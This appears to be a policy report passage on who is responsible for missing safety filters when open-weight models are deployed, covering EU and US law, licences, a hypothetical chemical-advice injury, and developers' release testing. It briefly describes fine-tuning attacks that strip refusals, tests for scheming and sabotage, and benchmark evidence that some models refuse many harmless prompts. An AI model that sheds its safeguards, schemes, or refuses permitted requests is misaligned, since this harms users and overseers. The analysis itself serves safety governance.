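A deployer can replace a missing filter only if it knows the filter is missing. A company that downloads R1 after trying DeepSeek's hosted version may not know that the hosted version's filter doesn't come with the weights. Deployers also can't account for anything else the developer doesn't disclose, such as how thoroughly it filtered the training data.

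Responsibility should therefore depend on what people could reasonably have known as well as on what they controlled. Buytaert's rule can accommodate this objection, because developers control their documentation. A developer that does not document a known gap takes on some of the deployer's responsibility.

Not knowing that a safeguard is missing only partly excuses a deployer, because DeepSeek's paper describes the filter and a deployer can test for gaps before launch. It seems fair to expect a bank to read the paper and run the tests, but harder to expect this of a shop with six employees.

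### An early division of tasks

In April 2024, the non-profit Partnership on AI and the code-hosting company GitHub held a workshop on who should do what. Partnership on AI's resulting guidance, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, lists 15 tasks and names one or more primary actors for each.

| Party | Tasks as a primary actor | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | 12 | Filtering training data, testing for misuse, building durable safeguards |
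| Application developer | 6 | Adding filters for the specific product, monitoring use |
| Hosting service | 5 | Moderating hosted models, acting against people who break the rules |
| Model adapter, who fine-tunes or optimises a model | 1 | Adding safety measures for a specific use |

Seven of the tasks belong to the model developer alone. Adapters are a primary actor for only one task, although they are best placed to remove a model's refusals. Partnership on AI suggests that policymakers may need to give adapters closer attention as their part of the industry matures.

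The guidance acknowledges that its list has limits. Hosting services enforce their rules through user accounts, which works better on people who upload models than on people who download them. With so many parties involved, there may also be tasks that no one is responsible for.

Since then, legislators have turned parts of the list into law. In the EU and California, developers of the most capable models must now assess risks and report incidents. Product-specific filters remain largely voluntary, and adapters have very few legal duties.

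### What the EU AI Act asks of model developers

The AI Act uses "provider" for two different parties. The provider of a general-purpose AI model is its developer. The provider of an AI system is whoever builds a product and offers it under their own name. An organisation that uses such a system is a "deployer". A company that builds an assistant on an open-weight model for its own website is probably both the provider and the deployer of that system.

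According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a copyright policy
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

None of these duties concerns how the model should respond to a harmful request.

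Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation and from appointing a representative. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who qualifies. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A model doesn't qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users, such as the 700 million monthly users in Meta's Llama licences. The developer must also publish the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a product. A deployer should therefore get some information even from an exempt developer, though the guidelines don't require a list of the safeguards that run only on the developer's own service.

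The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer of such a model must test it (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The European Commission (2025) considers that a model capable enough to pose systemic risk still does so when it has safeguards, and counts the safeguards only towards the developer's duty to reduce that risk.

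Developers can show that they comply by following the AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories agree to give companies building on their model the information they need, normally within 14 days of a request, unless the open-source exemption applies. They also agree to secure the weights, only until they publish them. Their commitment to keep systemic risks acceptable lasts for the model's entire life, even though they have few ways to reduce risk in copies they no longer control.

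The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission can also require a developer to recall a model, but if the weights have been published, a recall could only end official downloads.

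### When someone else changes the model

Someone who adapts a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's guide is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the adapter can't determine or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

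People can remove safeguards with far less computing power than the Commission's threshold. In *Deep Ignorance*, the longest attack retrained a model on about 300 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the original training. For a model of a given size, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the attack used about 0.05% of the original computing power, or about one six-hundredth of the threshold.

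Stripping the refusals from a very capable model could well count as a significant change in systemic risk. But the European Commission offers only compute as an indicator, and it currently expects few modifications to reach the threshold. The EU AI Act also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which probably excludes a hobbyist who posts an "uncensored" copy for free.

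A deployer can become a model's provider without modifying the model. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes use of its model in the EU, and a company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the Commission would treat that company as the model's provider. Deployers in Europe therefore have good reason to check the licence for such an exclusion.

### Duties for those who build on a model

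The duties of a company that builds on an open-weight model depend on what its product is for. The strictest apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, explains that someone whose modifications make a system high-risk may become its new provider. If the cleaning-supplies company turned its assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants, it would have to manage the risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight.

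These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to start most of them in August 2026, but the technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the duties of general-purpose model developers stayed on their original schedule.

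The amendment also covers deployers who have not been told enough about a system. When someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must give them technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. The provider is exempt if it clearly specified in advance that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

A separate rule requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a developer could make an agreement with everyone who downloads its weights. Terms that people accept before downloading might be enough, but the amendment leaves this open.

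The AI Act comes closest to requiring safeguards in a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not offer a system designed to make such images, or one that foreseeably produces them "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The preamble lists safeguards for both the weights, such as data cleaning and refusal training, and the deployment, such as prompt guardrails and output filters. The ban applies to deployers only if they use a system for the purpose of making such images.

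This wording could matter a great deal for open weights, because a deployer can remove a separate filter shipped with an image model by not installing it, which takes no significant technical modification. A developer that relied on the filter alone might break the ban, while one that had also cleaned the training data would have a better defence. However, the ban applies to AI systems, and no court has yet decided when weights alone count as one. The preamble says that corrective measures should take account of how a provider releases its system, for example as open source.

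### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives an injured person a claim for compensation, which the AI Act doesn't. The directive replaces product liability rules from 1985 and, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

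The preamble to the EU directive states that software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not for money the agent loses.

According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply security updates while it controls the software. A deployer that keeps running an old version of a model in its own product has that control, so it is more exposed to liability than the model's developer, which does not control downloaded copies.

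The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, as the recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* show. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the software's original authors, is liable for defects in it. A deployer that builds on a volunteer's model is therefore liable for the model as well as for its own work.

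The EU Product Liability Directive's exclusion for non-commercial open-source software may not cover models released by companies. Developers such as DeepSeek give away weights and sell access to the same models, so an injured person could argue that publishing the weights is part of the business. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. The exclusion also describes software with openly shared source code, and it is uncertain whether weights released without the training data qualify. If the exclusion doesn't apply, the developer could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, though it could defend itself by showing that the fault lay in the design of the finished product.

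EU countries have to write the directive into national law, and some are late. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. A directive does not bind private companies directly, so an Austrian claimant may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

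SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so a developer has to report on an open release as it would on a hosted one. The developer's framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights. That duty ends once the weights are published, as it does under the EU code.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The changes she agreed to before signing brought it close to California's law, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires a deployer to install a filter or gives an injured person a right to sue. The heavier duties do not apply to a smaller company's open release, however many people download it.

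| From | Rule | Who it binds |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models, with fines from August 2026 | Model developers |
| January 2026 | SB 53 | Developers of the largest models |
| August 2026 | EU duty to tell people they are talking to an AI | Companies that build assistants |
| 2 December 2026 | EU ban on systems that make sexual images of children or non-consensual intimate images | Companies that build systems, and people who use them for this |
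| 9 December 2026 | EU product liability | Manufacturers, including companies that build AI products |
| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models |
| December 2027 | EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Mainly companies that build them |

### What a licence can do

Many open-weight models come with a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0. These licences let people do almost anything with the model, but they provide it "as is", without warranty, and disclaim the developer's liability. The disclaimer mainly limits claims by the deployer, who accepted it. An injured customer has not accepted it, and under the new directive a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

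Other licences forbid certain uses, such as harassment or weapons work. In the EU, a developer who uses such a licence can still qualify for the open-source exemption, because the European Commission accepts safety restrictions that are proportionate to a significant risk and don't unfairly single out particular users.

Neither kind of licence gives the developer a practical way to enforce safe use. Partnership on AI points out that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence, and that somebody would have to pay for enforcement. The developer also has to discover the breach, which is unlikely when the model runs on a private machine. Even if the developer identifies the user and terminates the licence, the user's copy still works. Users may also respond to a strict licence by choosing a model with fewer restrictions and perhaps weaker safeguards.

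Use restrictions are more useful against companies with a reputation and a legal department. A company that ignored a written condition to add safeguards would also find it harder to argue that it didn't know they were needed.

### A case without a filter

Suppose the cleaning-supplies company launches its assistant in an EU country in February 2027. It uses an unmodified open-weight model below the systemic-risk threshold and adds no system prompt or filter. A customer has poured bleach down a drain and asks how to remove the remaining limescale. The assistant suggests an acidic descaler. The mixture gives off chlorine, and the customer spends two days in hospital.

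| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known | What it owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, tests, documentation, release | That the model makes mistakes, and that some people run it without a filter | A copyright policy, a training summary and information on use; possibly compensation |
| Company | Choice of model, system prompt, filter, testing | What its products contain, and that customers ask about mixing them | Notice that the assistant is an AI; reasonable care; probably compensation |
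| Customer | The question, and whether to follow the answer | Any warning on the bottles | Reasonable care for their own safety |

The company broke no rule in the AI Act by leaving out the filter, because a shop's assistant is not a high-risk system. The Act required little more than telling customers they were talking to an AI and taking some steps to train its own staff. The model developer had no duty under the Act to prevent this accident either.

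On Buytaert's principle, the company bears most of the responsibility. It knew which products it sold and could have added a sentence to the system prompt about never combining them. The developer could not tailor the model to that range of products. The developer would deserve a larger share of the responsibility if its tests had shown that the model often gives dangerous advice about chemicals and it had withheld the results.

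The customer's best legal claim is probably under the new product liability rules. The company offered the assistant under its own name as part of its business, and the customer suffered a physical injury. It shouldn't matter that the assistant was free to use.

But the company could reply that the harm came from information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument under the old rules in 2021, in *VI v Krone-Verlag*. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a painful reaction. The court held that the inaccurate tip did not make the newspaper a defective product. An assistant's answer resembles the tip in some ways, but it comes from software, which the new directive does cover. The courts will have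 to decide whether to treat harm from such an answer as caused by information or by software.

The customer would also have to prove a defect, and the missing filter may not be the best evidence of one. The question was innocent, so a filter that checks only prompts would have let it through. A filter that checks replies might also have missed the answer, as DeepSeek's often did with plain questions. A simpler argument is that an assistant on a cleaning company's website is defective if it tells people to make chlorine, whatever safeguards it has. Under no-fault liability, the customer doesn't have to identify the safeguard that would have worked.

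If the company pays, it may want to recover some of the money from the model developer, but a permissive licence will probably prevent that. The customer could try suing the developer directly, but would have to argue that the release was commercial and that the defect was in the model rather than in the company's design.

A claim based on carelessness would depend on national law. The court would ask whether a reasonable company would have added a filter or at least tested the assistant. Small guard models are free to download, which counts against the company. But most organisations in Darktrace's survey had no filter either, so the company could argue that it followed common practice. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the MEP Brando Benifei discusses the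 gaps left by the withdrawal and argues for a new European approach. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

The company's position would be worse if it had used an "uncensored" copy from an anonymous account. The original developer could say that somebody else had removed its safeguards. The person who removed them would almost certainly fall below the Commission's compute threshold, and would probably fall outside the product liability rules because they gave the copy away as a hobby. The customer might not be able to find that person anyway, in which case the company would have to answer alone.

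## What model developers' release guidance assumes

A deployer's blame for a missing filter depends partly on what the model's developer told the deployer. Most developers publish a model card, and a few also explain how they decide whether to release weights. A deployer needs to learn from these documents whether the developer tested the model without the safeguards it uses in its own service, which safeguards to add, and whether the developer supplies tools for adding them.

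The guidance also depends on assumptions about how deployers and attackers will behave. Some developers state those assumptions and a few test them, but others leave readers to infer them.

### What "tested without safeguards" can mean

A developer can test the model without any service filters, which approximates how an unmodified download will behave for an honest or careless deployer. A more demanding test first removes the model's refusals to find out what someone could get from an "uncensored" copy. The most demanding test trains the model further on harmful tasks, as a well-resourced attacker might.

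Google reports in the Gemma 3 model card, from March 2025, that it ran its safety tests without filters to see how the model itself behaved, and that it used only English prompts. For Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, Meta assessed everyday uses such as chatbots by testing the model together with its own filter, Llama Guard 3, applied to both prompts and replies. Those results don't apply to a deployer who leaves out Llama Guard.

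OpenAI went much further with gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI used a method called malicious fine-tuning to make the model as capable as it could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, and gave it access to a web browser during training. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

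OpenAI compared the results with the "High" capability level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, High means roughly that a model could give a novice real help in creating a known threat. OpenAI found that the ordinary gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in any of the framework's three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The fine-tuned versions didn't reach it in the first two either, although OpenAI used its own training tools, which few attackers could match. They also did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below High.

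This is strong evidence about the attacks possible in August 2025 but weaker evidence about later ones, because methods for drawing out a model's abilities improve and the weights remain available. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data, reusing a filter from GPT-4o, but the result for the fine-tuned model doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

Thinking Machines Lab used three kinds of testing for Inkling, the open-weight model it released in July 2026, and a smaller version called Inkling-Small. According to Thinking Machines Lab, its internal tests covered dangerous knowledge, direct requests for harmful content, and agents with tools. They also paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release:

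- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about self-harm or eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was in a test.

The third kind of testing was a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst case. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) also describes versions with suppressed refusals, which the company used to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. Casper and colleagues had found a published test of hostile fine-tuning for only one of ten popular model families from 2025, so the practice's adoption by a second American developer is a significant change. But Thinking Machines Lab gives mainly its conclusions, whereas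 OpenAI published a full paper on its method.

DeepSeek's new policy, published on 3 December 2026, commits the company to testing models without service filters. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that this applies to every model DeepSeek plans to release with open weights. Press accounts of the policy describe removing the filters, but not removing the model's refusals or retraining it to do harm. If DeepSeek removes only the filters, its tests will understate what a skilled attacker could get from the weights.

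### From test results to a release decision

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss on two comparisons. It compared a fine-tuned version of the model with the High level, which stays fixed when a competitor publishes a stronger model, and with existing open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without being fine-tuned itself, and OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. If OpenAI had used only the second comparison, critics could have objected that each release raises the baseline for the next. Using a fixed level as well partly answers that objection.

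OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined whether the fine-tuning experiments could show that an attacker would reach High. It reviewed only the two areas OpenAI had fine-tuned for, which excluded self-improvement. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights, so its review supports the method more than the decision to publish. The model card lists which outside recommendations OpenAI followed and which it didn't, so readers can judge some of the disagreement for themselves.

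Thinking Machines Lab makes release depend on the surrounding ecosystem as well as the model. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous if organisations can patch their systems quickly and detect attacks in progress. A developer could therefore withhold a model now and publish it unchanged once defences have improved.

The company acknowledges that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that anything that widens access for them also widens it for attackers. It therefore proposes releasing models in stages, such as monitored access through an interface, fine-tuning on the company's own servers, and early access for vetted defenders. At each stage it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

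Thinking Machines Lab based its release decision for Inkling mainly on marginal risk, concluding that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company says Inkling was not at the frontier, so the decision was fairly easy. For a model well ahead of other open releases, it would have to rely on the ecosystem condition, but its explanation of readiness lists kinds of defence without setting a level that would count as ready. The company states its assumption that the ecosystem is important, but it describes only tests of the model.

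### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek has published the most explicit rule for deciding between a hosted release and an open one. Its internal policy, described in a 12-page summary, requires separate approval for offering a model through its website and API and for releasing the weights for download. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the company assesses what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available on each release route can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Filters on DeepSeek's servers can therefore count towards approval of the hosted service but not of the weights.

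Distinguishing a model's abilities from its tendencies is useful for assessing the risk of accidents. A model that could deceive people but shows no tendency to do so is safer for an ordinary customer than one that deceives unprompted. The lack of that tendency is less reassuring when the weights are open, because an attacker can fine-tune the model to change the tendency while keeping the ability.

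DeepSeek assesses four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological threats
- harmful manipulation, such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

In each area, it compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model available and with leading closed models. The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers.

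| Tier | The model's level in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards, testing without service filters, and approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
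| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the ethics committee |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) emphasises that the tiers apply to each area separately, not to a model's overall ranking. A model could be mediocre at mathematics and writing but better than any other open model at breaking into computers. An average would hide that strength, but DeepSeek's method would put the model in L2 for cyberattacks even if it were in L1 for the other three areas.

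A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. It refers to categories from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For an L3 model, DeepSeek estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and must record a margin between that risk and the red line. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

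For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that still work after release. This favours measures that shape the weights, such as filtering the training data, over measures that run on DeepSeek's own servers. 程 describes DeepSeek's plans for data filtering and safety training but doesn't say which material the company would remove or how long the protection should survive further training.

DeepSeek's risk estimates must record each harm's severity and likelihood, the uncertainty of the estimate, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. If DeepSeek takes the cumulative contribution seriously, its policy covers risks that a purely marginal test would miss.

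DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek also requires a model's evaluators to be organisationally independent of those who manage its release.

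### What DeepSeek leaves to judgement

DeepSeek has set no numerical limits, and experts decide how close a model is to a red line. This is partly unavoidable, since there is no agreed unit for the risk of large-scale manipulation. But it means two competent committees could examine the same L3 model and disagree about whether it has a safety margin. The company has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the margin, so outsiders won't be able to check which committee was right.

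DeepSeek says that the card for each new general-purpose model will confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, name the areas of risk, summarise the results and give reasons for the release. The card will also include the results of outside evaluations, such as Concordia AI's evaluation of V4 Pro. A deployer could therefore read why DeepSeek thought the weights were safe to publish, but would not see the calculation behind the decision.

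The boundaries between tiers also move. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of cyberattack skills, the leading closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek has a new model that scores 65. That model is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a competitor releases an open-weight model the following week that scores 70, DeepSeek's model moves to L1 and no longer needs approval, though it is no less dangerous. DeepSeek can also move the boundary itself, because each open release that leads the field becomes the reference for the next one. The red lines could stop this, but DeepSeek doesn't require the red-line analysis for L1 models.

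Chinese journalists covering DeepSeek's policy raise practical doubts. 程 asks whether the company will keep up its unfiltered testing, how it will quantify a safety margin, and whether it can respond in time to problems found after release. 刘 doubts that AI companies will always follow their safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests. No law requires DeepSeek to follow the policy, although some of its models may separately fall under the EU's rules.

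The policy does respond to an earlier complaint. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for documentation that mentioned no pre-release safety testing. DeepSeek might have run tests without disclosing them, but readers could not tell. The company had published safety results for R1 earlier that year, so it could evidently do such testing. The new statement in each model card would at least make an omission visible.

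ChinaTechNews also notes that DeepSeek may offer its most capable models only as a hosted service, which could leave organisations that run models on their own machines with older or less capable versions. An organisation that values privacy would then have to choose between the newest model and keeping its data in-house.

### What developers tell deployers to add

OpenAI usually publishes "system cards", which cover a model together with the protections around it. It called its gpt-oss document a "model card" because other people will build the systems that run gpt-oss, and it expects them to make their own safety decisions. OpenAI says that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own service.

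That statement makes clear that the hosted safeguards are missing, but it does not say what they were. One of OpenAI's instructions is much more specific. The gpt-oss models write out their reasoning before answering, and OpenAI did not train that reasoning to follow its content rules, so it tells deployers to filter or summarise the reasoning before showing it to users. A company that displays the reasoning unfiltered could publish text that the model would not have put in an answer.

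Thinking Machines Lab's guidance for Inkling is more useful to deployers. It recommends filtering inputs and outputs, limiting how many requests a user can send, and monitoring, especially for products open to the public. It also advises deployers to test Inkling for their own use, language and customers, and to avoid medical, legal and safety-critical uses unless they add further training, validation by specialists, and human oversight.

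If the poison-control line followed this advice and fine-tuned Inkling on toxicology, the model's answers might become more accurate but its refusals might weaken, so the service would have to test both afterwards. The same risk applies more widely because, as Willison notes, Thinking Machines Lab intends Inkling mainly as a base for customers to fine-tune.

The company recommends filters because Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that are indirect or framed as role-play. Its own test results show that a deployer could easily miss this by looking only at StrongREJECT, a common test of refusals. Inkling scored 98.6% on it, and the five other open-weight models in the comparison scored between 98.5% and 99.8%. DeepSeek's V4 Pro also scored 98.6%, but on FORTRESS, which uses harder adversarial prompts, it scored 36.0% and Inkling scored 78.0%.

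FORTRESS also includes harmless prompts to measure excessive caution, and Inkling scored 95.9% on these. The closed model Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0% on the adversarial prompts, much better than Inkling, but only 55.1% on the harmless ones. Most of the alarming-sounding messages the cleaning company receives come from worried customers, so the more resistant model might be the worse choice for it.

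DeepSeek relies largely on documents. When it publishes weights, it says it will provide a model card, a technical report where applicable, and licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the four areas of risk. After release, it will follow public reports and research about the model and accept reports of problems. The published information should help deployers run the model safely in their own setting, but the listed measures do not include a filter. The R1 paper was more direct and recommended that deployers build a risk control system similar to DeepSeek's own.

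Meta and Google have told deployers in general terms to add safeguards. In the Llama 3.1 card, Meta said language models are "not designed to be deployed in isolation" and that it expected developers of agents to add protections around the model. In the Gemma 3 card, Google encourages developers to choose content safeguards that suit their product and policies. In 2023, Mistral disclosed on the download page for its first instruction-tuned model that the model had no moderation mechanisms.

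All this advice assumes that deployers will read the documents and act on them. The companies state this assumption fairly openly, but their release tests measure models and attackers, not whether deployers follow instructions. In the best available evidence, a survey by Darktrace, only about a third of organisations filtered prompts or outputs. A developer could test the assumption with little effort by surveying a sample of its business users or asking hosting companies how many customers turn a filter on.

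### The newest American releases

Two large American companies released open-weight models in the autumn of 2026 with different users in mind. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) promotes a model for coding and agents that runs on Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio, a desktop computer. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Until recently, anyone who wanted to run a model that large would probably have used a hosting company, which could have turned on a filter by default, but someone who runs the model on their own desktop doesn't go through a hosting company.

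Amazon presented Ergo in December as a model that companies could run on their own hardware or customise with their own data. In its announcement, Amazon (2026) emphasises speed, cost and results on coding tasks. Amazon released the weights under its own licence. Hugging Face's page for Ergo offers sample code that loads the model and sends it one user message, with no system prompt or filter. Hugging Face provides similar code for many models, so the example is weak evidence of Amazon's intentions, but a hurried deployer is likely to copy it.

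Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets out how the company identifies, assesses and manages severe risks unique to frontier models, and Amazon handles other risks under its broader responsible AI practices. If a model passed an assessment for severe risks, the cleaning company would learn almost nothing about whether Ergo gives safe advice on bleach. The same is true of assessments against OpenAI's High level and DeepSeek's red lines. A developer can therefore reasonably conclude that a model is safe enough to publish even though an ordinary deployer still has most of its own testing to do.

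### Who supplies the tools

Advice to add a filter is more useful if a filter is available, and deployers can usually combine one company's guard with another's model.

OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, nearly three months after gpt-oss. Meta, Google and Alibaba also supply guard models, but Petropoulos and colleagues noted that Alibaba presented no worst-case tests like OpenAI's in 2025. A developer can therefore provide tools for deployers and still publish little about what an attacker could do with its model.

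Thinking Machines Lab points deployers to Llama Guard, which it describes as compatible with Inkling. A text filter works with almost any chat model because it needs only the messages, but Inkling also accepts images and audio. If a cleaning company that uses Inkling lets customers send voice messages, it will need to transcribe them for the filter or find another check. Otherwise, a request that the filter would block in writing could get through as speech.

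People who download weights from Mistral or DeepSeek get less help with safety, because Mistral's guardrails run on its own servers and DeepSeek published only part of R1's filter.

A deployer who has a suitable tool still has to install it. Meta came closest to removing that step with Llama 3.1, when it included its safeguards by default in its published sample applications. Anyone who started from one of those samples would have had the safeguards unless they removed them.

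### NIST's draft guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses the same decisions in its voluntary guidance, AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. "Dual-use" here refers to models that could help with both legitimate work and serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025.

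NIST recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk, and make sure they can manage it before deployment. The second draft of its guidance emphasises marginal risk more, covers open models in more detail, and discusses what other organisations in the supply chain can do. This broadly matches OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab's later approach. Like them, NIST concentrates on deliberate and serious misuse, so its draft is much less useful to a careless deployer with a faulty chatbot.

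NIST also recommends monitoring for misuse after deployment. The developer of an open-weight model has no logs from copies that other people run, so it has to rely on public reports and on people who contact it, the two sources DeepSeek names in its policy.

### The guidance compared

The table covers the five developers whose documents describe both their testing and what they expect of deployers. The last column is about the assumption that deployers will add the missing safeguards.

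| Developer and document | Tested without service safeguards? | What deployers should add | Tools supplied | Assumption about deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3.1 card (July 2024) | Not for everyday uses, which it tested with Llama Guard 3 | Protections around the model, especially for agents | Llama Guard and sample applications that include safeguards | Stated, not tested |
| Google, Gemma 3 card (March 2025) | Yes, in English | Content safeguards suited to the product | ShieldGemma | Stated, not tested |
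| OpenAI, gpt-oss card (August 2025) | Yes, and after malicious fine-tuning | Extra safeguards in some contexts, and a filter or summary for displayed reasoning | gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025 | Stated, not tested |
| Thinking Machines Lab, Inkling card and statement (July 2026) | Yes, including with refusals suppressed and after fine-tuning | Filters, request limits, monitoring, human oversight and the deployer's own tests | None of its own; it suggests Llama Guard | Stated, not tested |
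| 程, on DeepSeek's policy (December 2026) | Required before any open release | Safeguards suited to the deployer's own setting | Model cards and, where applicable, technical reports | Mostly implied |
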